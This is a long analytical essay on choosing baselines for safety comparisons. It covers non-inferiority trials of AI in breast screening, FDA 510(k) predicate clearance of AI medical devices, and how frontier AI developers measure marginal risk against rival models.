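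The panel often had good reason to overrule the AI. In 36 of the 84 cases with a known location, the software had marked the wrong place. But if the researchers had judged the AI by the panel's decisions, all 93 cases would have counted as false alarms. The panel's decisions are therefore a poor measure of whether the AI was right, though they are essential for predicting what AI will change in a real clinic.

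Averaging results across studies can be misleading when their baselines differ. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, combines MASAI and AI-STREAM with ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. The combined result is 13% more cancers found, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. The reviewers advise against using this figure because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

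### When "no worse" proves little

A non-inferiority result is useful only if the trial could have exposed a bad treatment. The FDA calls this ability assay sensitivity. Schumi and Wittes imagine a trial in which a mix-up gives half of each group the new drug and the other half the old one. The two groups will have similar results however bad the new drug is. The mix-up would help the new drug pass a non-inferiority trial, but would make it fail a trial meant to show that it is better than the old one.

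Under the FDA's guidance, a trial that finds a real difference between its treatments has demonstrated assay sensitivity. MASAI found such a difference in cancer detection but no clear difference in interval cancers, so it directly demonstrated assay sensitivity only for detection.

Researchers also have to assume constancy, meaning that the comparator still works as well as it did in the earlier trials. Suppose better general care has cut the heart attack rate in untreated patients from 10% to 7%, while the rate in patients on the old drug is still 6%. The old drug now prevents only 1 heart attack per 100 patients. A new drug with a rate of 7.5% would be within the 2-point margin, but patients taking it would have more heart attacks than untreated patients.

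Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software alongside normal screening at two London services in late 2023 and early 2024, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold using mammograms from around 2016. Since then, some of the X-ray machines had changed and the human readers had become better at not recalling healthy women. The AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers had to adjust the threshold after about two weeks.

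Human readers could also get worse. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists might come to rely too much on AI. A future trial that used such radiologists as its comparator would have a weaker baseline than MASAI did, even if the procedure were still called "double reading".

For a coding agent, a claim that a safeguard is "no worse than manual approval" fails mainly because M1, the benefit of manual approval over no safeguard, is so small. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, so with a margin of 10 points, a safeguard that caught about 4% could be found non-inferior in a large enough test. If the safeguard were compared with users late in a session, who caught about 5%, it could pass without blocking anything.

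Adding a third group with no treatment solves much of this problem, because the trial measures M1 directly. If the heart attack rates are 10% without treatment, 6% with the old drug and 6.5% with the new one, the trial can evidently distinguish a working drug from no treatment. If all three rates are 6%, the old drug did nothing for these patients, so matching it is no evidence that the new drug works.

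For a coding agent, testers can run the same tasks with manual approval, with the new safeguard and with neither, using fake data so nobody gets hurt. A company shouldn't run these tests on systems that hold its customers' records. In breast screening, leaving a third of mammograms unread would be unethical, but where single reading is normal, researchers could include a group with one radiologist and no AI. Such a group would have been informative in MASAI, because the AI group not only had AI but also had just one reader for most of its mammograms, unlike the control group.

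### Biocreep

Even well-run non-inferiority trials can lead to worse treatment if researchers compare each new product with the previous one. Statisticians call this biocreep. In the heart drug example, drug A has a heart attack rate of 6%. With a margin of 2 percentage points, drug B is acceptable at a rate of 8%. If researchers then compare drug C with drug B and use the same margin, drug C is acceptable at 10%, the same rate as with no treatment.

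The same could happen with successive versions of screening software. If each version were allowed to result in 20% more interval cancers than the last, four updates could double the number. This matters especially for medical devices, since US regulators clear many of them by comparison with an earlier device.

However, the worst case is unlikely if each trial is sound. A drug that is truly 2 points worse than its comparator passes a test with a 2-point margin only about 2.5% of the time, so two such drugs in a row would both pass about 1 time in 1,600. Smaller losses are a more realistic danger, because with 5,000 patients per group, a drug that is truly 1 point worse passes about half the time.

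Breast screening shows little sign of biocreep so far. The margin in MASAI allowed 20% more interval cancers, and the AI group had 12% fewer. Warren and colleagues allowed a 5-point fall in the catch rate and saw a 1.2-point rise. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. But these researchers all compared AI with humans, and losses could still build up once companies start comparing new software with old.

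False positives deserve as much attention as missed cancers. Kelly and colleagues also allowed the share of healthy women whom the AI correctly cleared to fall by 5 percentage points. The first reader's false-positive rate was 4.8%, so the AI could have roughly doubled it and still been non-inferior. The AI's actual rate was 5.7%, about 19% higher. That increase was well within the margin, but a few more of the same size would send many more healthy women for needless tests.

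The remedy is to base every margin on the original comparison drug, A. If a new drug may be at most 2 points worse than A, and drug B could already be 1.45 points worse, drug C can be at most 0.55 points worse than B. This protects patients but makes trials much larger. If B and C are equally good, with a heart attack rate of 6.5%, a trial with a 2-point margin needs about 2,400 patients per group to have an 80% chance of success. With a 0.55-point margin, it needs about 31,500. If A is still available and doctors still consider it acceptable, comparing C directly with A would require a much smaller trial.

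Anchoring is easier with software, because a new version can read old images. Lång and colleagues plan to store MASAI's mammograms so that researchers can test updated algorithms against the trial's outcomes. Researchers could then test every new version on the same cancers as the original, at little expense. These tests can't show how radiologists would respond to the new version's advice, though, and the stored images will become less representative as X-ray machines change.

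## Clearing AI medical devices by equivalence to earlier ones

Most AI software that helps doctors read medical images needs authorisation from the FDA before a company can sell it in the United States. Companies usually get this authorisation by showing that their product is equivalent to a device already on the market, which the FDA calls the predicate. This route, named 510(k) after a section of the law, requires a baseline. The company proposes the predicate, and the FDA can reject it.

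### How the FDA compares two devices

The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the decision as a flowchart:

1. Is the predicate legally on the market? It may be a device sold before 28 May 1976, when Congress set up the present system, or one that itself came through 510(k).
2. Do both devices have the same intended use? If not, the FDA refuses clearance.
3. Do they have the same technology, including materials, design and energy source? If so, they are "substantially equivalent" and the new one can go on sale.
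4. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the FDA refuses.
5. If they don't, do acceptable tests show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate?

The second step is less strict than it sounds, because "intended use" means a device's general purpose, and devices for different diseases or patients can share one. For example, the FDA treats a metal plate for fractures in the middle of a long bone and a plate for fractures at the ends as having the same intended use. But it counts treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, as a new intended use for an instrument cleared for destroying heart tissue, because evidence that the instrument destroys tissue safely doesn't establish that patients' heartbeats will improve.

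At the fourth step, the FDA would refuse to clear a laser for dissecting embryos if its predicate were a mechanical tool, because only the laser could harm the embryo with heat. Such refusals are rare, and only about 10% of all refusals result from a new intended use.

The last step resembles a non-inferiority test, but the law sets no numerical margin. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) says that a device somewhat riskier than its predicate may still be cleared if it brings more benefit. Companies mostly rely on laboratory and software tests. In 2014, the FDA's main device office asked for clinical data in fewer than 10% of submissions.

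### What equivalence leaves unproved

Let E be a device's benefit to patients, after subtracting any harm. The benefit of a new device over having no device is then

E_new − E_none = (E_new − E_predicate) + (E_predicate − E_none)

The 510(k) comparison covers only the difference between the new device and the predicate. To show that the predicate is better than nothing, the FDA relies partly on its earlier decision about the predicate. If that decision also rested on a comparison, any direct evidence would have to come from a still earlier device. There may be none if the comparisons lead back to a device sold before 1976, because most of those reached the market without any review.

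The FDA illustrates this comparison with a home blood glucose meter. These meters have fairly large errors, so the company tests the new meter against an accurate laboratory instrument and checks whether it performs as well as the predicate, an older meter, does against the same kind of instrument. The laboratory result serves as the correct answer and the older meter as the baseline. A new meter that passes is no worse than the older one, but the test can't show whether people who measure their glucose at home are healthier than those who don't.

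This gap matters more for AI that assists a skilled person. Suppose that an established program and a new one each catch 85 of 100 tumours on X-rays, with the same false-positive rate. If radiologists catch 90 tumours with or without either program, neither program helps them find tumours. If they catch 80 without help and 92 with either program, both are valuable. The two programs would be equivalent in both cases.

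*Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie et al., 2010) describes a knee implant that was cleared against one baseline after doing badly against another. Its manufacturer, ReGen, ran a two-year randomised trial in which surgeons removed damaged cartilage from patients' knees and gave some of them the implant as well. The implant showed no benefit over surgery alone on any of the three main clinical measures. ReGen then applied for 510(k) clearance, using surgical meshes for hernias and shoulder injuries as predicates. It argued that the main evidence should be laboratory tests, such as tests of how well the implant held stitches. The FDA refused twice, then cleared the implant in December 2008.

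Patients needed to know whether the implant improved on surgery alone, and the trial had already addressed that. Comparing it with a hernia mesh was a much easier and much less relevant test. The FDA later criticised its own handling of the case, including how it had given in to pressure from ReGen and its supporters in Congress. Hines and colleagues, who worked for the consumer group Public Citizen, chose their cases to illustrate weaknesses, so they don't show how common such cases are.

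### Routes without a predicate

The highest-risk devices usually need premarket approval, which requires the company to provide direct evidence that its device is safe and effective. According to Hines and colleagues, this usually requires one clinical study, while a new drug typically needs at least two.

Premarket approval still involves choosing a baseline, because a clinical study needs a comparator. Hines and colleagues give the example of an implanted nerve stimulator for depression, which showed no clear benefit in its only randomised trial (p = 0.25). Its maker therefore compared the patients' condition after a year with that of a separate group, which it had not assigned at random or followed over the same period. The director of the FDA's device centre approved the stimulator, overruling more than 20 colleagues.

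De Novo is a route for devices that have no suitable predicate but don't carry enough risk to need premarket approval. The FDA judges the device directly, and later devices can use it as a predicate. Until 2012, companies could apply only after the FDA had refused them 510(k) clearance.

Neuronetics used both routes for a device that treats depression by applying a magnetic field to part of the brain. It first applied through 510(k), with electroconvulsive therapy, which uses an electric current to cause a seizure, as the predicate. But the company's trial compared the device with a sham version, and the difference was only 1.7 points on a 60-point scale, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.057). Even a clear advantage over the sham would not have shown that the device worked as well as electroconvulsive therapy. The FDA refused the 510(k) but later allowed the device onto the market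 through De Novo, for a modified use that the company had identified by reanalysing the same trial.

### From a drug test to a cancer test

One chain of predicates connects a test for illegal drugs, cleared in 1995, to a cancer test cleared in 2008. The cancer test, the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test, helps doctors work out where a tumour started. It measures the tumour's RNA, which reflects how active its genes are, and scores how closely the pattern resembles those of 15 common cancers. Its predicate was a program that looks for signs of autoimmune disease in blood. That program's predicate was a system for identifying drugs, according to Bio-Rad's *BioPlex 2200 Medical Decision Support Software* (2005).

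| | Remedi drug system | BioPlex software | Pathwork test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year cleared | 1995 | 2005 | 2008 |
| Sample | Urine or serum | Serum or plasma | Frozen tumour tissue |
| What it analyses | Chemical profile | Antibodies | RNA |
| Database for comparison | Known drugs | Samples from earlier patients | Tumours with a diagnosis |
| Result | Drugs that may be present | Possible autoimmune diseases | Similarity to 15 cancers |

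The devices share little except software that matches a sample to a database. Even so, the FDA classified the cancer test under the regulation for amphetamine tests, according to the agency's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes.

The equation above doesn't help with a chain like this. We can't estimate how well one device identifies cancers by adding up how well a second identifies drugs and how well a third recognises autoimmune disease.

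Hines and colleagues say that the drug test led to the clearance of the cancer test simply because both use computers to compare samples with a database. This criticism of the legal comparison is fair, but they leave out the evidence Pathwork submitted about the cancer test itself. In a study of 545 tumours, the test agreed with the existing diagnosis for 487 (89.4%), disagreed for 34 and gave no clear answer for 24. Each laboratory had to reach at least 80% agreement, with no more than 10% disagreement.

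That requirement is an acceptability threshold, and the study checked the test's results against existing diagnoses. The study didn't use the predicate, because software for antibodies can't analyse a tumour. So the predicate made the cancer test eligible for 510(k) but provided no evidence that the test worked. Bio-Rad likewise tested its product on samples from 908 patients at rheumatology clinics.

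But the answer key covered only tumours that doctors had been able to diagnose, and the FDA's summary rules out using the test to establish the origin of tumours they can't diagnose. The study also didn't compare the test with a pathologist working on the same tumours, or check whether the test led to better treatment for patients.

Tumours from outside the 15 types were a bigger problem. The test wrongly matched 122 of the 143 that Pathwork tried (85%) to a cancer on its list. If they made up 10% of the tumours doctors sent for testing, about 15% of the origins it named would be wrong, compared with 6.5% in the main study. The summary warns that the test can't distinguish these tumours from the 15 types, and the FDA's *Pathwork Diagnostics Tissue of Origin Test* (2008) records the clearance as "With Limitations".

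Innolitics' *Tissue of Origin Test Kit-FFPE* shows that versions of the test cleared in 2010 and 2012 became predicates for another version. These comparisons were between tests for the same thing, so they are much more informative than the earlier comparison with the autoimmune software.

### Predicate creep

Critics call this gradual change in what devices are and do "predicate creep". It differs from biocreep, in which each treatment can be slightly worse than the last. With predicate creep, every device may work well, but the latest one differs so much from the original that the original's safety record is no longer relevant.

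Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. They found 50 distinct devices under 15 FDA product codes, which group similar devices. The ancestors included freezing instruments, one of them from 1981, and a surgical sponge. Earlier versions of the robot had combined several familiar kinds of tool into a much more complex machine.

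Comparing each part with an older tool can miss problems that arise only when the parts work together. The FDA rejects "split predicates", where a company takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another. But it accepts several predicates with the same intended use, and Lefkovich and Rothenberg found that most of the large jumps in technology came about this way.

They didn't investigate whether the creep had harmed anyone, and they accept that a much-changed device can still be safe. Product codes are also a rough measure, because the FDA may change a code for administrative reasons. The da Vinci Si had 24 recalls, all at the middle of the FDA's three levels of seriousness, but that number doesn't show whether a stricter review would have prevented them.

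The recall of a metal hip implant is better evidence that predicate creep can do harm. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite earlier research on the implant, the DePuy ASR XL, which combined three features from different predicates and went on sale without clinical testing. DePuy had to recall it because it shed particles.

### AI devices authorised in 2024

Almost all AI medical devices now take this route. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) covers all 168 devices with machine learning that the FDA authorised in 2024, of which 159 (94.6%) came through 510(k) and the other 9 through De Novo. The median review took 151 days for 510(k) and 372 for De Novo, so companies have a strong reason to find a predicate.

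The predicates were recent, with a median of 2.2 years since their own clearance. This can be an advantage, because a recent program is probably closer to what hospitals would otherwise buy. But doctors have little time to discover a predicate's faults before another company relies on it. If each device in a chain were cleared 2.2 years after its predicate, a decade would contain four or five generations of devices.

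The 2024 devices had 141 distinct main predicates, of which 50 (about 35%) did not use machine learning. Comparing a machine-learning device with one of those can be reasonable. If an older program measures the heart by fixed rules and a new one learned to do so from examples, a company can test both on the same scans. But the older program's record can't reveal faults specific to machine learning, such as poor performance on patients unlike those in the training data. The researchers traced only one generation of predicates, so they can't say how many chains eventually lead to a device without machine learning.

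Only 49 of the 168 public summaries (29.2%) gave both sensitivity (the catch rate) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate). The FDA may have seen results that the other summaries leave out, and these measures don't apply to some products, such as programs that sharpen images. Still, a hospital that wants to compare a new diagnostic program with its own radiologists will often find too little in the public record to do so.

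### Recalls and missing clinical tests

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). Of these recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices.

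Lee and colleagues estimate that 96.6% of AI devices go through their first year without a recall, so the 43.4% figure is not the share of devices recalled within a year. The recalls are also concentrated in a few products, with an average of three per recalled device.

Compared with devices that had reported clinical validation, those without it had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty. Because recalls are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks. For example, if 3% of devices with reported validation had a recall, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that about 8% of the others did.

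This association is a reason to worry about missing clinical tests, but it doesn't show that their absence causes recalls. Companies weren't assigned at random to test their devices, and those that did may also have had better engineers. The kind of product could matter too. At least 27 of the recalls involved physical or biochemical hazards, which a clinical test of an algorithm's accuracy might not have revealed. Diagnostic and measurement errors accounted for 109 recalls, and earlier clinical testing could more plausibly have caught some of those errors.

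Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A widely used product gives people more chances to notice a fault, which may partly explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues could not count faults that companies fixed with ordinary software updates. They also relied on public reports of validation, so some devices they counted as untested may have had unpublished tests. Because they compared AI devices only with one another, their results can't show whether patients would have been better off without AI.

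### The case for comparing with a predicate

Despite these problems, requiring a clinical trial for every new device would be wasteful. If every new version of breast-screening software needed a trial like MASAI, for example, hospitals would be stuck with old versions for years. In 2006, the average review took 54 days for 510(k) and 283 days for premarket approval. According to Hines and colleagues, the FDA clears or approves about 3,000 applications a year.

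A predicate's long record can also reveal faults that a trial often can't, because some are so rare that they appear only after many thousands of patients have used a device. For types of device with long histories of safe use, the FDA may accept more limited testing. The case for relying on a predicate's record is strong for a surgical tool that has barely changed in 20 years, but weak for an AI program whose predicate has been on sale for two years.

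The FDA can also demand more evidence when the differences between devices are larger. It first considers the description of the device, then laboratory tests, then animal studies and finally clinical data. If the evidence falls short, it can refuse clearance, and the company may reapply with better data. A 510(k) submission can therefore include substantial evidence, such as Pathwork's study of 545 tumours. However, the law requires the FDA to ask only for the minimum it needs to decide whether a device is equivalent to its predicate. A trial showing that doctors do better with the device than without it will often exceed that minimum.

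Lefkovich and Rothenberg point out that some creep is necessary, because a rule against any change would also prevent improvements. They suggest mapping all predicates so the FDA can find the large jumps and ask for extra evidence there, such as a small clinical trial. This seems better than treating every change alike, though it would need much fuller records than the FDA has published.

Companies could also choose better predicates. The law excludes devices that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found to be mislabelled or adulterated, but a recall doesn't automatically disqualify a device. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite an estimate that about 4.3% of devices use a recalled predicate. In 2018 the FDA considered publicising devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, to encourage companies to use newer ones.

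The FDA had changed its approach by the time it published a draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023). An old implant may have valuable long-term safety data, while recent software may have better protection against cyberattacks. The draft therefore advises companies to look at a predicate's record, not just its age, and to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or recalls caused by their design.

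### What one clearance proves about the next device

In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review. With an exemption, companies could have sold new products of those types without first showing the FDA how they compared with an earlier device. The refusal suggests that the FDA doesn't consider one radiology program's clearance good enough evidence about another, even if both do the same job.

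The FDA took a similar position on updates in its 2014 guidance. If a company changes how its software analyses a patient's anatomy, it may have to test the new version on patients to check that it performs as well as the old one. This makes sense for machine learning because two versions can have the same purpose and similar average accuracy but miss different patients. Developers of general-purpose AI models face the same difficulty when they argue that a new model is similar enough to one they have already tested.

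But a company can make some updates without a new submission if its first application included a plan specifying those changes and the FDA authorised the plan. Only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had such a plan.

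## Frontier AI developers that measure risk against other models

Companies that build the most capable AI models can mostly choose their own baselines, unlike makers of medical devices. They set them in published policies on how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve of these policies, reports that legislation now draws on them.

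Many developers consider marginal risk, which is how much a new AI model adds to the risk that would exist without it. Their estimate depends on which other models they assume would exist.

### One model, two marginal risks

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 review of developers' policies, describes two main baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

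Suppose that the yearly chance of some catastrophic misuse is 1% without modern AI and 3% with the models already on the market. A company's new model would raise the chance from 1% to 3% if it were the only one, but only from 3% to 3.2% alongside the others. If R(S) is the risk when a set of models S is available, m is the new model and E is the set of existing ones, the two marginal risks are

pre-AI: R(m) − R(none) = 3% − 1% = 2 points

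post-AI: R(E and m) − R(E) = 3.2% − 3% = 0.2 points

A safeguard that made the new model harmless would therefore prevent either 2 points of risk or a tenth of that.

The review found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes Amazon's policy, which compares a model with "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". In 2025, "existing tools" could already have included other companies' chatbots, and more tools become available every year.

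### What the policies allow

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues, most of them researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published policies used competitors' models as a baseline, though some did so only implicitly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since revised their policies.

The most explicit clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which allows the company to lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that lowering its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, but OpenAI (2026) still describes the framework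 as the foundation of its approach.

The promise to stay more protective is weaker than it sounds, because the minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 40%, OpenAI could lower its rate to 41% and still keep the promise. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

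OpenAI uses a different baseline to decide whether a model needs these safeguards. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningfully more help than unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A rival's release therefore can't keep a model below the threshold, but it can affect how strongly OpenAI safeguards the model. The 2021 baseline also appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

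Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes rivals' models in the ordinary decision about whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. The company reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. The framework attaches none of OpenAI's conditions to this comparison. It doesn't list rivals' safeguards as a consideration when deciding whether to deploy models that can do AI research. But for those models too, the company may match other companies' protection against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

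Until February 2026, Anthropic had a clause much like OpenAI's, which it justified by saying that its contribution to the risk would be small. The clause is gone, but comparisons with rivals arguably matter more to Anthropic now. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever other developers do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone.

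Anthropic can also defend going ahead by arguing that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. These conditions make the reasoning easier to criticise, but they don't limit how much risk Anthropic may accept.

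Meta has moved away from an unusually lenient baseline. Under its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which by Meta's definition, quoted by Williams and colleagues, meant that the catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. If two companies had released equally dangerous models, neither model would have qualified. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, under which Meta considers whether a model would "substantially contribute", as two equally dangerous models both could. However, Meta still sets its weapons thresholds by "uplift", the extra help a model provides, so whether a model meets them depends on how much help people are assumed to have already.

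### Why compare with rivals at all

The argument for the competitor baseline is strongest when the risk is theft of model weights. If anyone can download an equally capable model for free, a thief gains very little by stealing the developer's weights, and money spent on guarding those weights would prevent more harm elsewhere. Williams and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to permit this comparison for security when the other model is openly available.

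Safeguards against misuse also block legitimate users. Suppose a filter on biology questions stops 100 dangerous requests a year along with 5,000 harmless ones from students and researchers, or 50 harmless requests for each dangerous one. If the people behind 95 of the dangerous requests get the same help from another company's model, the filter prevents only 5 cases of misuse and blocks 1,000 harmless requests for each case it prevents.

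Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. This could well be true, but a company that just didn't want to fall behind would make the same argument, so the argument needs better evidence than the company's own opinion of how responsible it is.

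Other industries rarely accept this kind of reasoning. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. A competitor clause does the opposite by comparing a model with one whose protections are worse.

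### What a company would have to know about its rival

To use a competitor clause properly, a company has to judge that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. If each judgement had an independent 80% chance of being right, all three would be right about half the time.

Even 80% may be optimistic. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. A developer that can't be sure about its own model will know much less about someone else's. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't always detect them by using the model. A company also has a reason to err toward judging its rival careless if that judgment would save it money.

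The judgement about total risk depends on how people would misuse the models. Suppose that 100 people try to misuse a well-known model and its safeguards stop them all. If 70 switch to an unprotected rival and 30 give up, the safeguards still keep 30 people from misusing either model. People might give up because they haven't heard of the rival, don't realise what it can do or find it difficult to run. Some may also do more harm with two unprotected models than with one, if the models are good at different things.

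Measuring risk against other models makes little sense for accidents, because one company's lack of safeguards doesn't reduce the harm to another company's users. Suppose an unprotected chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, perhaps by giving bad medical advice. If two companies have 10 million users each and one removes its safeguards, about 100 people are harmed. If the second company then removes its safeguards too, about 100 more are harmed.

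Williams and colleagues are also sceptical about applying the argument to loss of control over AI. If one poorly protected model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, adding a second with the same independent chance nearly doubles the total risk, to 1.99%. The risk could rise further if the models interacted.

### Five small increases

A post-AI baseline also rises each time somebody releases a more dangerous model. Suppose that five releases each add 10% to the previous level of risk:

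| Release | Risk (start = 100) | Increase over previous level | Increase over start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 161 | 10% | 61% |

A company that accepted any increase of up to 10% over the previous level would approve all five releases, but one that allowed at most 25% over the starting level would reject the third. If the releases continued, the risk would more than double by the eighth.

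This drift resembles predicate creep in medical devices, but the five releases could come from five different companies. Each company could truthfully report that it had added only 10% to the risk, and none would be responsible for noticing the total increase of 61%. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up.

Measurement error makes the drift harder to see. If every company estimated its own increase at 5%, the estimates would imply a total rise of 28%, less than half the real one. Nobody can measure a 5% or 10% change in the chance of a rare catastrophe, so each company would probably report finding no meaningful increase.

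A 61% rise may still be tolerable. If the starting risk was one in a million per year, the final risk would be less than two in a million. But a company that only compares its model's risk with the previous level cannot tell whether the total has become too high.

### Two developers and one attack

The competitor baseline can also hide the value of safeguards that work only if every developer has them. Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models, and an attacker can do 100 units of harm if either model lacks safeguards.

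| | B has no safeguards | B has safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A has no safeguards | 100 | 100 |
| A has safeguards | 100 | 0 |

If neither developer A nor developer B has safeguards, each can correctly report that adding its own would prevent no harm, even though adding both sets would prevent all of it.

Now suppose that both companies have safeguards and B removes its own. The harm rises to 100, and A's safeguards no longer prevent any of it. Under a competitor clause, A could remove its safeguards too and correctly say that it hadn't increased the risk. But this would make the harm harder to undo. While A still had safeguards, B could have eliminated the harm by restoring its own. Once A has removed them, both companies would have to restore their safeguards.

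Whether a promise from developer B to add safeguards is enough to persuade developer A to add them too depends on how much of the harm A cares about. Suppose safeguards cost each developer 10 units and prevent 100 units of harm, but only if both developers have them. If A cares about all 100 units, it should add safeguards as long as it thinks B is more than 10% likely to have them, so a credible promise from B would be enough. But if A cares only about the 5 units it would lose itself, through lawsuits and lost customers, safeguards aren't worth it even if B certainly has them. Only a legal requirement or a large enough fine would then change A's decision.

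Anthropic designed its commitments about competitors for situations in which promises help. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic commits to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay its own models until it can. If it is clearly in the lead, it also commits to delay if needed. If competitors are careless, it commits only to strongly consider pausing.

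Two companies with this policy could each end up waiting for evidence about the other. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Outside audits of both companies would therefore make such commitments much more useful.

With more developers, the individual effects can look even smaller. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the concept for justifying unacceptable risks. A commenter worked through an example with three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The first to succeed determines the outcome, and there is only a 10% chance that its AI is safe. The chance of disaster is then

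(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%

With two developers, the risk would be 86.4%. Each of the three could therefore say that it adds less than 3 points, and together their contributions would make up less than 9 of the 89 points. Averaging each developer's contribution over every order in which the three could have entered the race, as for the two security filters, gives each about 30 points. The probabilities are invented, but the gap between 9 and 89 would exist even if every developer measured its marginal risk correctly.

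### Individual and joint effects

The individual effect of A's safeguards is the right figure for A's engineers if they have a fixed budget, must choose between two safeguards this month, and can't influence B. It is also the right figure for a government that has power over A but not B. In either case, counting harm that B's model will enable anyway would exaggerate what the safeguards achieve.

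A government that can regulate both companies needs to know the joint effect. If it added up the individual effects from A's and B's reports, it would conclude that a rule requiring safeguards would prevent no harm, when it would prevent 100 units. Companies negotiating a common standard need to know the joint effect for the same reason.

Many real decisions fall in between, because companies influence each other. Suppose B has no safeguards, but would be 20 percentage points more likely to add them if A did so first. A's safeguards would then prevent 20 units of harm on average, twice their cost, even though they would prevent none if B's behaviour stayed fixed. Anthropic's word "unavoidably" matters here because a company's baseline shouldn't include risks that the company could help to avoid by setting an example or agreeing to an audit.

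Courts have faced a similar problem in assigning blame. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have developed cancer anyway. Under a "but-for" test, a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened without their conduct, so every owner might escape liability. Some legal systems drop the test in such cases and hold each owner responsible. An AI company that removed its safeguards because a rival had none might also be held liable, especially if it had previously acknowledged the danger.

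### A trial with 153 novices

All these calculations depend on an estimate of how much a model helps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a consensus threshold for models that significantly help non-experts create biological threats compared with "other baseline resources". Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) also warns that information alone may not be enough, since people need laboratories and dangerous materials.

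In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups and gave them real laboratory tasks that together modelled part of the process of producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025. The control group could use the internet but no AI models, so its results gave a pre-AI baseline.

In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the control group. The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices finish the whole process, but it gives only weak evidence against a moderate effect. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, and 7 points better would mean that AI had doubled the completion rate. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times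 as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

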